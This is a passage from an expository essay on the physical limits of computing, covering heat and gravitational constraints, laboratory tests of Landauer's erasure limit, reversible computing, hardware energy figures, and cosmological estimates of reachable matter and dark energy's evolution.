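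Sandberg applied the same reasoning to ordinary heat. If a solid ball can withstand 600 kelvin and gives off P watts per cubic metre, its radius can be at most 22/P kilometres. A ball giving off one watt per cubic metre can be 44 kilometres across, while one giving off a kilowatt per cubic metre can be 44 metres across. He notes that a sphere is the worst shape for cooling because it has the least surface for its volume. Coolant pipes leading to wide radiators relax the limit, but they make the machine larger and its signals slower.

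A colder machine can also make fewer errors. If an energy barrier of 10^-19 joules, about the strength of a molecular bond, separates a stored 0 from a stored 1, the factor that governs how often heat flips the bit is about 3 × 10^-11 at 300 kelvin and about 4 × 10^-32 at 100 kelvin. Reversible operation does not use up the barrier energy, so a high barrier adds no heat. Cosmic rays and design faults still cause errors in a cold machine, and colder surfaces radiate less heat.

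### The costs of size and density

Signals take longer to cross a larger computer. In a solid ball 9,000 kilometres in radius, light takes 0.03 seconds to travel from the centre to the surface. If the ball's switches work in a picosecond, as Sandberg assumes, each can operate 30 billion times before the light arrives. In a swarm of machines orbiting a star at Earth's distance from the Sun, the average delay between two members is about 11 minutes.

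These delays limit how much of the machine can work on one chain of thought, though they do not reduce the number of operations. Sandberg estimates that a humanlike mind running at normal human speed could spread across about 30,000 kilometres. A mind that ran a million times faster would have to fit within about 30 metres.

Making a computer denser shortens the delays, but strong gravity slows it down. To a distant observer, a clock at the surface of a ball of mass M and radius R runs slow by a factor of √(1 − 2GM/Rc²). For Earth, the slowdown is less than one part in a billion. For a ball of 1.4 solar masses with a radius of 10 kilometres, similar to a neutron star, the factor is 0.77, so a computer there would deliver 23% fewer results per second to someone far away.

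Sandberg, in *Answer to 'computronium and time dilation and Bremermann's limit'*, estimates the density beyond which gravitational time dilation outweighs the benefit of packing in more matter. A rough calculation shows why such a limit exists. If computing output is proportional to mass times the clock rate at the surface, adding mass to a ball of fixed size raises output until 2GM/c² reaches two thirds of the radius, then lowers it. For a 10-kilometre ball, the peak is at about 2.3 solar masses. Clocks deeper inside run slower still, so the real peak comes at a lower mass.

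Gravity rules out some designs. One machine in Sandberg's 1999 review packs 5 × 10^35 kilograms into a ball with a radius of about 100 kilometres and relies on rotation to hold it up. A black hole of that mass has a radius of about 740,000 kilometres, so the ball would collapse however fast it spun.

### Using spacetime to speed up a computer

Gravity and motion can also work in a user's favour. Instead of making the computer faster, the user could arrange to experience less time while it runs. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, define the time advantage α as the time that passes for the computer divided by the time τ that passes for the user. They argue that a user and a computer able to survive energies up to E are limited, over long periods, to roughly

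(ln α) / τ ≤ E,

in units where ħ and c equal 1.

In flat spacetime, the user can gain an advantage by accelerating while the computer coasts between the same two meeting points, as in the twin paradox. Someone who accelerated at Earth's surface gravity for 20 years could meet a computer that had been running for about 30,000 years. Quantum field theory predicts that an accelerating observer feels heat at a temperature proportional to the acceleration (the Unruh effect). A user who can survive temperatures up to T is therefore limited to ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ.

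This limit is very loose. At 300 kelvin, it would let the advantage multiply by e about 10^14 times every second, but the user would have to accelerate at about 7 × 10^22 metres per second squared. The result matters mainly because it rules out an infinite advantage. Once dark energy dominates the universe, the advantage also stops growing. With the eventual expansion rate that Ord expects, a traveller accelerating at Earth's surface gravity could never gain more than a factor of about 18 billion.

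General relativity alone seems to allow a user to receive the results of an infinitely long computation in a finite time. A computer could run forever outside an idealised rotating black hole and send its results to a user who falls in. By the time the user reached a second boundary inside the black hole, all of the computer's infinite running time would have passed. The user could then learn whether any given program ever stops, which no ordinary computer can determine in every case.

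The scheme requires a black hole that never evaporates. Borsten and Kim exclude permanent holes using "swampland" conjectures, which are conditions that many theorists expect any consistent theory of quantum gravity to meet. Supplying constant heat to prevent evaporation would eventually destroy the computer. A single fall could still give an advantage above the limit, and the user could break the limit in the long run by repeating the trick in one black hole after another. To rule this out, the argument relies on another proposed principle, that nobody can cross the inner boundary intact.

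Borsten and Kim read the Bekenstein bound as the matching limit for memory. If a computer has diameter D and N possible memory states, then (ln N)/D ≤ πE, which has the same form as the limit on time. Exotic physics might seem to offer ways around this too, such as storing data in a huge variety of particle types, or in the exact value of a field that can take any value at no energy cost. Their answers to the various schemes rest on very different foundations:

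| Scheme | What stops it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| User accelerates through flat space | Heat from acceleration | Quantum field theory |
| User circles a universe that closes on itself | Energy and momentum of the vacuum | Quantum field theory, in a simplified two-dimensional model |
| Computer flies to the edge of a universe with negative dark energy | A rare high-energy particle destroys it | Quantum field theory and an order-of-magnitude estimate |
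| User falls into a rotating black hole | Evaporation and a deadly inner boundary | Conjectures about quantum gravity |
| Memory uses many particle types | A cap on the number of types | Conjecture about quantum gravity |
| Memory uses the value of a field | Caps on its range and on the precision of measurement | Conjectures about quantum gravity |

The argument about fields is the weakest, because Borsten and Kim derive the cap on precision partly by assuming the Bekenstein bound, which the cap is supposed to protect. The argument about particle types has better support, because Casini's version of the bound holds in flat space for any number of types and does not depend on any conjecture about gravity.

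The limit on time also assumes that the user has a body. Borsten and Kim acknowledge that a mind consisting purely of data could travel as a light signal and experience no time on the way. This would shorten the wait for that mind but would not increase the number of operations the computer can perform with its matter and energy.

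## Laboratory measurements of the heat cost of computing

The quantum speed limit concerns the energy a computer must hold, whereas the heat it must release depends on how many bits it erases. Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum heat per erased bit in 1961, but nobody tested his result directly until 2012. Experimenters have since come within a few per cent of that minimum, though only with simple one-bit devices that take seconds or minutes to erase a bit. An ordinary logic gate releases more than 200,000 times as much heat.

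### Deriving the limit by counting states

The Landauer limit holds because the laws of motion never merge two distinct states into one, as Frank explains in *Physical Limits of Computing*. If the surroundings of an unknown bit could be in any of W microscopic states, the bit and surroundings together have 2W possible states. A reset leaves the bit in one known state, so the surroundings must end up with at least 2W possible states.

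Absorbing heat Q at temperature T multiplies their number of states by e^(Q/kT), where k is 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Doubling the number therefore takes

Q = kT ln 2.

The minimum heat released by erasing one bit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 K, a little above room temperature, so erasing a terabyte would release at least 23 billionths of a joule. At 2.725 K, the temperature of the microwave radiation that fills the sky, the minimum is 2.6 × 10^-23 joules per bit, or 110 times less. The sky will be colder still in the far future, which gives anyone with many bits to erase a reason to wait.

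T is the temperature at which the machine finally releases its heat. A chip in a refrigerator at 3 K releases less heat per bit, but the work of pumping that heat up to room temperature brings the total back to at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Only a machine that radiates directly into a cold sky keeps the total lower.

An imperfect reset can cost less. If it puts the cell in the right state with probability p, the cell keeps some of its entropy, and the limit falls to

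Q = kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

A reset that works every time releases at least 0.69 kT of heat, but one that works 95% of the time can release as little as 0.49 kT. Experimenters therefore have to check how often their resets succeed before comparing the heat with Landauer's figure.

Physicists also use Landauer's principle to explain why Maxwell's demon fails. The demon is an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, and so seems to extract work from a gas at a single temperature. The usual explanation is that it must eventually reset its memory, which takes at least as much work as it extracted. Some physicists still reject this account, and *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes the demon's failure to the entropy produced by measurement instead.

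### A bead between two laser spots

A group in Lyon reported the first direct test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the full account. The group held a silica bead two micrometres wide in water, using a laser beam that jumped between two spots a micrometre apart 10,000 times per second. Each spot was a well that could trap the bead. The bead stood for 0 in the left well and 1 in the right.

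To erase the bit, they first dimmed the laser over one second. This lowered the barrier between the wells from more than 8 kT to about 2.2 kT, low enough for random collisions with water molecules to carry the bead across. They then moved the water past the bead so that a steadily increasing force pushed it into the left well, whichever well it had started in. Finally, they stopped the flow and raised the barrier again.

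The heat was too small for any thermometer to register, so the group filmed the bead 502 times per second and calculated the heat from the force of the water and the bead's movements, averaging over a few hundred runs for each setting. Longer pushes released less heat, and the excess over the limit was inversely proportional to the duration of the push. Their fit gives about 1.5 kT for a 10-second push and 0.72 kT for an infinitely slow one. Theory predicts 0.69 kT for the infinitely slow push, and each measured average is uncertain by about 0.15 kT.

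Two features of the analysis weaken this result. The bead did not always end up in the left well, and the group averaged only the runs in which it did. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, attributes the incomplete erasure to limited control over the shape of the wells and gives the limit for such partial erasure as 0.13 to 0.49 kT. The group also left out the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, which they estimated from simulations at about a tenth of Landauer's figure.

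In some runs the bead released less heat than the limit, and in a few it absorbed heat, because random kicks pushed it in the needed direction. The limit applies only to the average over many runs.

### A trap made of feedback

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided incomplete erasure by replacing physical wells with simulated ones. Every 10 milliseconds, a camera photographed a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide. A computer calculated the force a double well would exert on the particle at that position, and electrodes applied it. This let the experimenters give the wells any shape they liked, and they chose a barrier of 13 kT, high enough that the particle almost never crossed it by accident.

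To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier, tilted the wells to one side, raised the barrier and removed the tilt. As a control, they ran the same steps without the tilt. The particle could then end in either well, so the number of possible states stayed at two and the cycle erased nothing.

The work fell as the cycles grew longer, for both erasure and the control. Extrapolating to infinitely slow cycles gives 0.71 kT for erasure and 0.05 kT for the control, each with an uncertainty of 0.03 kT, compared with predictions of 0.69 kT and zero. This is the most convincing of the tests, because the control shows that moving the barrier up and down takes almost no work by itself, which ties the heat to the loss of a possible state. At finite speed the work is higher. The fit to the data gives about 2.1 kT for erasure in a 15-second cycle, three times Landauer's figure.

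### Magnets and other devices

In *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*, Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2016) tested flat nickel-iron alloy magnets less than 100 nanometres across, which are closer to computer memory than beads in water. More than 10,000 electron spins in each magnet point the same way and act as one, and the two directions along the magnet's long axis stand for 0 and 1. A magnetic field across this axis removed the barrier between the two directions, and a second field along the axis then pushed every magnet into the 1 state.

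The group bounced a laser off about 10,000 magnets and used the reflected light to track their magnetisation as the fields changed. Plotting magnetisation against field gives a loop for each axis, and the difference between the areas of the two loops is the energy lost. At 300 K they measured 6.1 × 10^-21 joules per bit, with an uncertainty of 1.4 × 10^-21. This is about twice the limit, and they attributed the excess mainly to magnets misaligned by about a degree. A larger set of runs between 300 K and 400 K gave 4.2 × 10^-21. Sweeping the fields through a full loop took 20 minutes. The figures leave out the energy used by the external electromagnets, which a working memory would have to supply.

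Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Landauer Erasure using magnetic tunneling junctions*, used a similar method on the cells used in magnetic memory chips. They report 4.1 × 10^-21 joules per reset, with an uncertainty of 2.0 × 10^-21, and equate this with the Landauer limit, kT ln 2. At 300 K, however, this value is kT, or 1.4 times the limit. The uncertainty is too large to distinguish the limit from a value twice as high.

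Going slowly may not be the only way to approach the limit. *Quantum-enhanced Landauer erasure and storage* (2017) describes an experiment on a crystal of magnetic molecules. A strong sideways field helped the spins change direction by a form of quantum annealing, so they did not rely only on heat to carry them over the barrier. The work for a reset reached the limit while the operation stayed fast.

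Neri and López-Suárez (2016), in *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, came close to the limit with a micromechanical device and measured how the heat varied with the chance that a reset failed. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes a test of the reverse process, in which a device holding single electrons at about a tenth of a kelvin converted one bit of information into nearly kT ln 2 of work.

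### A test without a bit

Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024) studied a more general version of Landauer's principle in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*. This version relates the change in any system's entropy to the energy that flows into its environment, whether or not the system stores a bit.

The experimenters held two clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms side by side, each 49 micrometres long, with a barrier between them low enough for atoms to tunnel through. They then raised the barrier over about two milliseconds, which isolated the clouds from each other and drove them out of equilibrium. They let the clouds evolve for up to 65 milliseconds before releasing them. As the clouds fell, they overlapped and formed stripes, which the experimenters used to measure differences between the clouds' quantum phases. Taking a picture destroyed the clouds,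 so they repeated the experiment many times to reconstruct how the state changed.

The researchers treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its environment. Very little energy passed between the two, and most of the change came from growing correlations between them. The measurements agreed with calculations from quantum field theory. The experiment extends Landauer's principle to thousands of interacting atoms, but it did not involve erasing a bit, so it does not show how close erasure can come to kT ln 2.

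### Computing without erasing

If the heat comes from erasing information, a computer can release less of it by erasing less. The control in the feedback trap suggests this, and other laboratories have measured the same effect. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) cites a 2012 experiment in which Orlov and colleagues moved charge through a resistor without losing information and released far less than kT ln 2. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes another test, in which a reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT released only 0.01 kT.

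Most programs do lose information, though. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so an output of 0 isn't enough to identify the input. A machine can avoid the loss by keeping every intermediate result, but its memory would fill up and eventually have to be erased, so this would only postpone the heat that Landauer's limit requires.

Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way to remove a computation's leftover data without irreversibly erasing it. The machine records each step as it runs the program, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards. The backward run returns the memory that held the record to its blank state but leaves the copy of the answer intact.

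As an example, take a program that checks whether four bits a, b, c and d are all 1. It needs three AND gates: one for a and b, one for c and d, and one for the two results. The machine has three blank working cells, x, y and z, and a blank cell for the answer. A Toffoli gate can do the work of each AND. If all four inputs are 1, the cells change as follows:

| Step | Operation | x | y | z | Answer |
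|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Flip x if a and b are 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Flip y if c and d are 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Flip z if x and y are 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Copy z into the answer cell | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Repeat step 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Repeat step 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | Repeat step 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Applying a Toffoli gate a second time undoes it. The machine must reset z before x and y, because z can return to 0 only while x and y still hold the values that flipped it. At the end the machine holds its input, its answer and three blank, reusable working cells. A machine that reset x, y and z as if their values were unknown would release at least 3kT ln 2 of heat, or 8.6 × 10^-21 joules at 300 K. Bennett's method takes seven steps instead of three and has no such minimum.

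Real hardware still loses some energy to friction or electrical resistance at each reversible step. When switching is gradual, this loss falls in proportion to speed, so a device that runs ten times slower releases about a tenth of the heat per step. If a problem splits into parallel parts, ten slow devices can do the work of one fast device with about a tenth of the heat. *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (Bennett, 1982), however, discusses idealised models by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli that compute at finite speed with no dissipation and no errors.

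### What a reversible machine still has to erase

Each answer, like the one in the example, takes up a blank cell, so once memory is full the machine has to erase old answers or find fresh blank matter. Meier and Yamasaki (2023), in *Energy-Consumption Advantage of Quantum Computation*, separate the energy needed to reset memory from the energy lost in the gates. Better engineering can in principle keep reducing the gate losses toward zero, but resetting the memory for a new task takes a minimum amount of energy set by the entropy of what it holds. Even that minimum assumes a reset that leaves some small error, because a perfect reset would take unlimited energy or time.

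The history also takes up memory while the program runs. In the simplest form of Bennett's method, a program of a trillion steps needs about a trillion history cells, although the machine can reuse them all afterward.

Bennett's method cannot eliminate the heat from correcting errors either. A machine that corrects a flipped bit keeps a record of which bit flipped. Running the program backwards cannot clear this record, because the program did not cause the error. Noise keeps causing errors, and correcting them produces new records for as long as the machine runs.

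Correcting errors can release very little heat when the errors are rare. If a bit has a one in a million chance of flipping between checks, the result of a check is almost always "no error" and contains on average only 0.00002 bits of entropy, so the minimum heat per check is 0.00002 kT ln 2. Pirovano (2025), in *Landauer cost in a continuous vacuum/no-vacuum measurement*, calculates the same saving for a detector that repeatedly tests whether a microwave cavity is empty. If the detector clicks in about 5% of its time slots, each entry in its record holds 0.28 bits, so the minimum heat is 28% of Landauer's figure for an unknown bit. Reaching this minimum requires a reset designed for the unequal odds of the two results. A simple reset that treats every entry as unknown releases at least the full kT ln 2 per entry.

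### Where hardware stands

*A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* compiles figures for the energy that present devices use. The table compares these figures with the limit at 300 K. The first four rows give the energy used at the device, and the rest give the electricity drawn from the wall.

| Operation | Energy (joules) | Multiple of kT ln 2 at 300 K |
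|---|---|---|
| Ribosome, per bit of protein sequence | 9.3 × 10^-20 | 32 |
| Bare transistor, one switching event | 3.2 × 10^-17 | 11,000 |
| Logic gate driving three others, one switching event | 6.5 × 10^-16 | 230,000 |
| El Capitan supercomputer, per bit of a result | 2.6 × 10^-13 | 90 million |
| Projected large quantum computer, per qubit reset | 1.3 × 10^-5 | 4 × 10^15 |
| Willow quantum processor, per qubit reset | 6.0 × 10^-4 | 2 × 10^17 |

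The logic gate's energy use is 5.4 orders of magnitude above the limit, or 5.7 counting the fuel that power stations burn to supply its electricity. Under the industry's roadmap, each switching event would use about half as much energy from 2033 as it does now, which would barely narrow the gap. Much of the energy goes into charging the wires and transistors to a voltage distinguishable from thermal noise, and the gate loses this energy as heat each time it switches. El Capitan uses about as much energy per bit of a result as 400 switching events, because moving data and running memory also take power.

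The ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells from genetic instructions, is much closer to the limit. The comparison is loose because copying a template does not have to erase anything, so it has no minimum heat per bit. But the ribosome does show that molecular machinery can handle information reliably with a small fraction of the energy a chip uses.

Quantum computers are at the bottom of the table even though their logic gates are reversible. Noise keeps adding entropy to their qubits, and error correction has to remove it. In each cycle, the machine uses some qubits to check their neighbours for errors, then resets the qubits it used for checking. Google's Willow chip has 48 of these and completes a cycle in 1.1 microseconds. The figure in the table comes from taking the power drawn by the apparatus around an earlier chip, about 26 kilowatts, and dividing it among Willow's resets.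 Most of that power was unrelated to the resets themselves.

A projected machine with 20 million qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number, the kind that protects encrypted messages, in eight hours. It would draw about 125 megawatts and use a gigawatt-hour in all. If it resets half its qubits every microsecond, the Landauer minimum heat for all its resets at 300 K is less than a thousandth of a joule. Error correction is unavoidable, but the minimum heat it must release is a negligible part of the energy present designs would use.

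The hardware closest to Bennett's idea is adiabatic superconducting logic. Its circuits change state gradually, so most of the energy in a signal returns to the power supply. Ayala and colleagues reported 1.4 × 10^-21 joules for each Josephson junction, the superconducting switch in these circuits, and Takeuchi and colleagues measured about 10^-20 joules for each bit a gate handles. Both figures are for circuits at 4.2 K, where the Landauer limit is 4.0 × 10^-23 joules, so they are about 35 and 250 times the limit.

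Keeping the circuits cold takes much more energy than running them. To move one watt of heat from 4.2 K to room temperature, an ideal refrigerator needs 70 watts, a large helium plant about 230, and a small cooler up to 10,000. With a large plant, the measured gate would use about 2.3 × 10^-18 joules of electricity per bit, which is 800 times the limit at 300 K but roughly 280 times less than an ordinary logic gate uses. With a small cooler, most of this advantage over the ordinary gate disappears.

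Erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat, while reversible steps on single devices can release far less. The evidence that large reversible machines could do the same is much weaker. Such a machine would need billions of gates, a power supply that recovers their energy at every step, and enough error correction to keep them in agreement. Hong and colleagues could exclude the energy used by their external magnets because they were testing a law about the bit itself, but a computer's energy use includes everything that drives its bits.

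## Astronomical measurements of how much can be reached

The limits on speed, memory and heat apply to each kilogram of matter or each erased bit, so the total computation also depends on how much matter a probe can reach. Astronomers estimate this by measuring how fast the universe has expanded so far, fitting an equation to the measurements and extrapolating it into the future. If dark energy keeps its present density forever, the event horizon is 16.5 billion light years away, but surveys published in 2025 and 2026 hint that the density is changing.

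### How astronomers measure the expansion

Light stretches along with the space it crosses. If its wavelength has tripled on the way, the universe was a third of its present size when the light left, so a galaxy's redshift gives the scale factor a at that time. Astronomers also need the galaxy's distance, which is harder to measure.

One method uses Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose peak brightness is nearly the same after astronomers correct for their colour and how quickly they fade. The fainter one looks, the farther away it is. At redshift 0.5, a supernova looks about 30% fainter than it would if the universe contained only matter. This dimming led two teams to announce in 1998 that the universe's expansion is speeding up.

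Another method uses baryon acoustic oscillations, a faint regularity in the positions of galaxies. Sound waves in the hot early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie about 480 million light years apart than a little nearer or farther. Astronomers use this length as a ruler, since it looks smaller on the sky when the galaxies are farther away. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement by the Dark Energy Survey, which mapped galaxies from a telescope in Chile. The survey found that galaxies at redshift 0.85 are 19.5 times as far away as the ruler is long, or about 9.4 billion light years.

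The same ruler appears at a far greater distance in the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from when the universe was about 1/1,100 of its present size.

### From the expansion to the horizon

The Friedmann equation connects the expansion rate to the contents of the universe. If space is flat on large scales, as measurements indicate, it reads

H² = H₀² (Ωr / a⁴ + Ωm / a³ + ΩΛ).

H is the expansion rate, the fraction by which distances grow per unit of time, when the scale factor is a. Its value today is H₀, the Hubble constant. Ωr, Ωm and ΩΛ are the shares of today's energy density in radiation, matter and dark energy, which add up to 1. Matter thins out as the volume grows, so its term falls as 1/a³. Radiation thins out faster because its wavelength also stretches. Dark energy of constant density does not thin out, so it eventually dominates the expansion. Ord uses 0.000098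 for radiation, 0.308 for matter and 0.692 for dark energy. His H₀ is 1/(14.4 billion years), or 67.9 kilometres per second per megaparsec, where a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years.

While the scale factor grows from a₁ to a₂, light covers a comoving distance of

D = c ∫ da / (a²H), with a running from a₁ to a₂.

For light from a distant supernova, a₁ is the scale factor when the star exploded and a₂ is 1, so each measured distance constrains H between the explosion and today. The event horizon is the same integral with a running from 1 to infinity, so it depends on future values of H, which nobody has observed. If dark energy is constant, H approaches a constant, the integrand falls as 1/a², and the integral converges to 16.5 billion light years. In a universe containing only matter, the integrand would fall only as 1/√a, and the integral would grow without limit.

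Newer measurements barely change the distance to the horizon as long as dark energy stays constant. Camilleri and colleagues used 2,884 supernovae to estimate the matter share at 0.310, with an uncertainty of about 0.012. Any value in that range, combined with Ord's H₀, gives a horizon between 16.4 and 16.6 billion light years. The Hubble constant matters more, because the horizon distance is inversely proportional to it. Methods that build outward from the distances of nearby stars tend to give about 73 kilometres per second per megaparsec, which would reduce the horizon distance to 15.3 billion light years and the volume inside it by a fifth.

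### The reach of a coasting probe

Expansion slows a coasting probe because the galaxies farther along its path are already receding in the direction it is going. The probe's momentum, measured against the galaxies around it, falls as 1/a. For a launch speed v, let

b = (v/c) / √(1 − v²/c²).

When the scale factor has grown to a, the probe moves at a fraction b / √(a² + b²) of the speed of light. A probe launched at half light speed has b = 0.58, and it has slowed to 28% of light speed by the time the universe has doubled in size. One launched at 99% has b = 7.0 and is still moving at 96%. Putting this fraction into the distance integral gives the farthest point a coasting probe can reach:

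R = c ∫ b da / (a²H √(a² + b²)), with a running from 1 to infinity.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) solved equivalent equations numerically, using the then-current values of 71 for the Hubble constant and 0.73 for the dark-energy share. They multiplied the reachable volume by the average density of bright galaxies. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with Ord's constants and his galaxy density.

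| Launch speed | Reach, Armstrong and Sandberg | Galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg | Reach with Ord's constants | Galaxies at Ord's density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1.24 billion parsecs (4.0 billion light years) | 1.16 × 10^8 | 4.3 billion light years | 3.1 × 10^8 |
| 80% | 2.33 billion parsecs (7.6 billion light years) | 7.62 × 10^8 | 8.1 billion light years | 2.1 × 10^9 |
| 99% | 4.09 billion parsecs (13.3 billion light years) | 4.13 × 10^9 | 14.2 billion light years | 1.1 × 10^10 |

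The newer constants extend the reach by about 6%, which increases the volume by about a fifth. Most of the difference in the galaxy counts comes from how many small, faint galaxies each estimate includes. Ord gets 17.5 billion galaxies inside the event horizon, which he rounds to 20 billion, and he warns that surveys may find many more faint ones. These would greatly raise the count but add much less matter, so the reach is a more dependable guide to the amount of raw material.

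Stopping to relaunch helps slow probes most. At 50% of light speed, a craft that relaunches to maintain its average speed gets nearly twice as far as one that coasts and can visit seven times as many galaxies. At 99%, it can visit only about 50% more galaxies.

### What delay costs, and what gravity keeps

The comoving radius of the region still open to light shrinks by about one light year per year. Ord estimates that about three galaxies a year slip out of reach, or thousands of stars every second. As a share of the whole, the loss is tiny for a very long time:

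| Delay before departure | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only our own group |

The shares are nearly the same for any craft that can sustain at least 2% of light speed, although a slower craft can reach fewer galaxies and so loses fewer. Below 2%, the shares depend on which galaxies are nearby. A craft leaving Earth's neighbourhood at less than about 0.2% of light speed cannot escape the Milky Way.

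A craft that travels at a constant speed gets to half of the galaxies it will ever reach within 30 billion years of setting out, and to 99% of them within 100 billion, when many small stars will still be burning.

Gravity binds the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies into the Local Group, which will stay together while everything else recedes. Ord calculates that the group's last neighbours will pass out of reach in about 150 billion years, while two earlier simulations gave 100 and 175 billion. Within about 450 billion years, the whole group will have merged into a single galaxy.

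A civilization could end up with more than 55 galaxies by moving before then. The Virgo cluster, about 50 million light years away, has around 1,000 galaxies that gravity will also keep together, and larger clusters lie farther away.

### Is dark energy weakening?

Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If w is exactly −1, the density is constant. If w is above −1, the density falls as space expands, and if w is below −1, it rises. Expansion can keep accelerating forever only if w stays below −1/3. To test for change, most analyses fit the formula

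w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

in which w₀ is the value today and wₐ sets how different it was in the past. Constant dark energy means w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

In March 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, published an analysis of its first three years of galaxy positions. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) notes that these positions alone show no strong preference for dark energy that changes over time. Combined with the cosmic microwave background, they favour changing dark energy at 3.1σ. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3σ result about once in 370 tries. Physicists normally want 5σ, about one in 1.7 million, before announcing a discovery.

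When the DESI team added supernovae, the strength of the result depended on which of three collections they used. Other groups have since corrected all three:

| Supernova collection | With DESI's 2025 data | After correction | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ | Masses of the galaxies where the stars exploded |
| Union3 | 3.8σ | 3.4σ | The same masses |
| Dark Energy Survey | 4.2σ | 3.2σ | Calibration and the treatment of dust |

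The corrections brought the three collections close together and removed the most impressive figure. The last row also shows that the combined result is sensitive to small changes. Recalibrating the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae shifted the result from those supernovae alone by less than 0.2σ, but moved the combined result by 1σ. Each data set constrains a different combination of w₀ and wₐ, so a small shift in one can noticeably move the values that fit them all.

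Camilleri and colleagues merged Pantheon+ with the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae in September 2026 and processed every supernova the same way. Combined with galaxy positions and the microwave background, their sample favours changing dark energy at 3.3σ, with w₀ = −0.86 and wₐ = −0.60. With those values, the density of dark energy peaked about 3.5 billion years ago and has fallen by only about 5% since. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for extra adjustable numbers, only weakly favoured change. A companion paper on the host galaxies, also titled *Supernovae Unite* (2026), reports that the three corrected collections agree with one another. It also reports that each favours changing dark energy at about 3σ when combined with galaxy positions and the microwave background.

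George Efstathiou, a cosmologist at Cambridge, thinks the signal comes from the supernovae and not from dark energy. He and other critics compared supernovae that appear in both Pantheon+ and the Dark Energy Survey's collection, and found that the brightness gap between near and distant ones differed between the two collections. Members of the Dark Energy Survey answered that most of the difference comes from better modelling and from corrections, which the critics had left out, for supernovae too faint to detect. *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (2026) argues that disagreement between collections justifies more testing but does not by itself prove hidden errors.

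One way to check this is to leave out the supernovae. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) used the full Dark Energy Survey, including the slight distortion of galaxy images by the gravity of matter in front of them. The survey's own data departed from constant dark energy at 2.2σ, and adding DESI and the microwave background raised this to 3.0σ. Without the supernovae, the combined data still departed at 2.6σ. Faulty supernova calibration therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though 2.6σ is weak evidence by itself.

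The significance of the signal also depends on the formula chosen for w. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, tried five formulas with three supernova collections and got significances from 2.1σ to 3.7σ. The fits also put w below −1 in the past and above −1 today. Abbott and colleagues point out that w cannot cross −1 in the simplest theories, in which dark energy is a single field. If the signal is real, it needs more complicated physics, such as an interaction between dark energy and dark matter or a change to the law of gravity.

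Cosmologists disagree about whether dark energy is fading. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by DESI. Efstathiou notes that the DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, and adds, "I'm more confident than that that their interpretation is wrong." A more radical claim, based on supernovae, is that the expansion has stopped accelerating. *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reported in June that astronomers had rebutted it.

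The hint of weakening is currently at about 3σ, and more data are coming soon. DESI finished its planned five-year survey in April 2026 and expects to publish results from it in 2027, according to *最大宇宙二维彩色地图发布* in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (2026). The European space telescope Euclid released its first large catalogue in November 2026, and *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* (Aussel, 2026) gives June 2027 as the date for the measurements that cosmologists need.

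### How each possibility changes the horizon

The table gives the distance integral for several possible futures. All rows use Ord's values for H₀ and the matter share, except the best-fit row, which uses that fit's own matter share.

| Dark energy | Event horizon (billion light years) | Volume compared with constant dark energy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (w = −1) | 16.5 | 1 |
| Weakens slowly (w = −0.9 forever) | 19.4 | 1.6 |
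| Fades away (Camilleri and colleagues' best fit, extended) | None | No limit |
| Strengthens (w = −1.1 forever) | 14.3 | 0.65 |

Slow weakening would leave the picture much as it is, with a horizon somewhat farther out and somewhat more matter inside it.

Strengthening dark energy would do worse than shrink the horizon. If w stayed at −1.1, distances would become infinite in about 115 billion years, which cosmologists call the Big Rip, and the expansion would tear apart even the Local Group before then. Current measurements point away from this, since every combination of data that Abbott and colleagues tried gave a best fit with w above −1 today.

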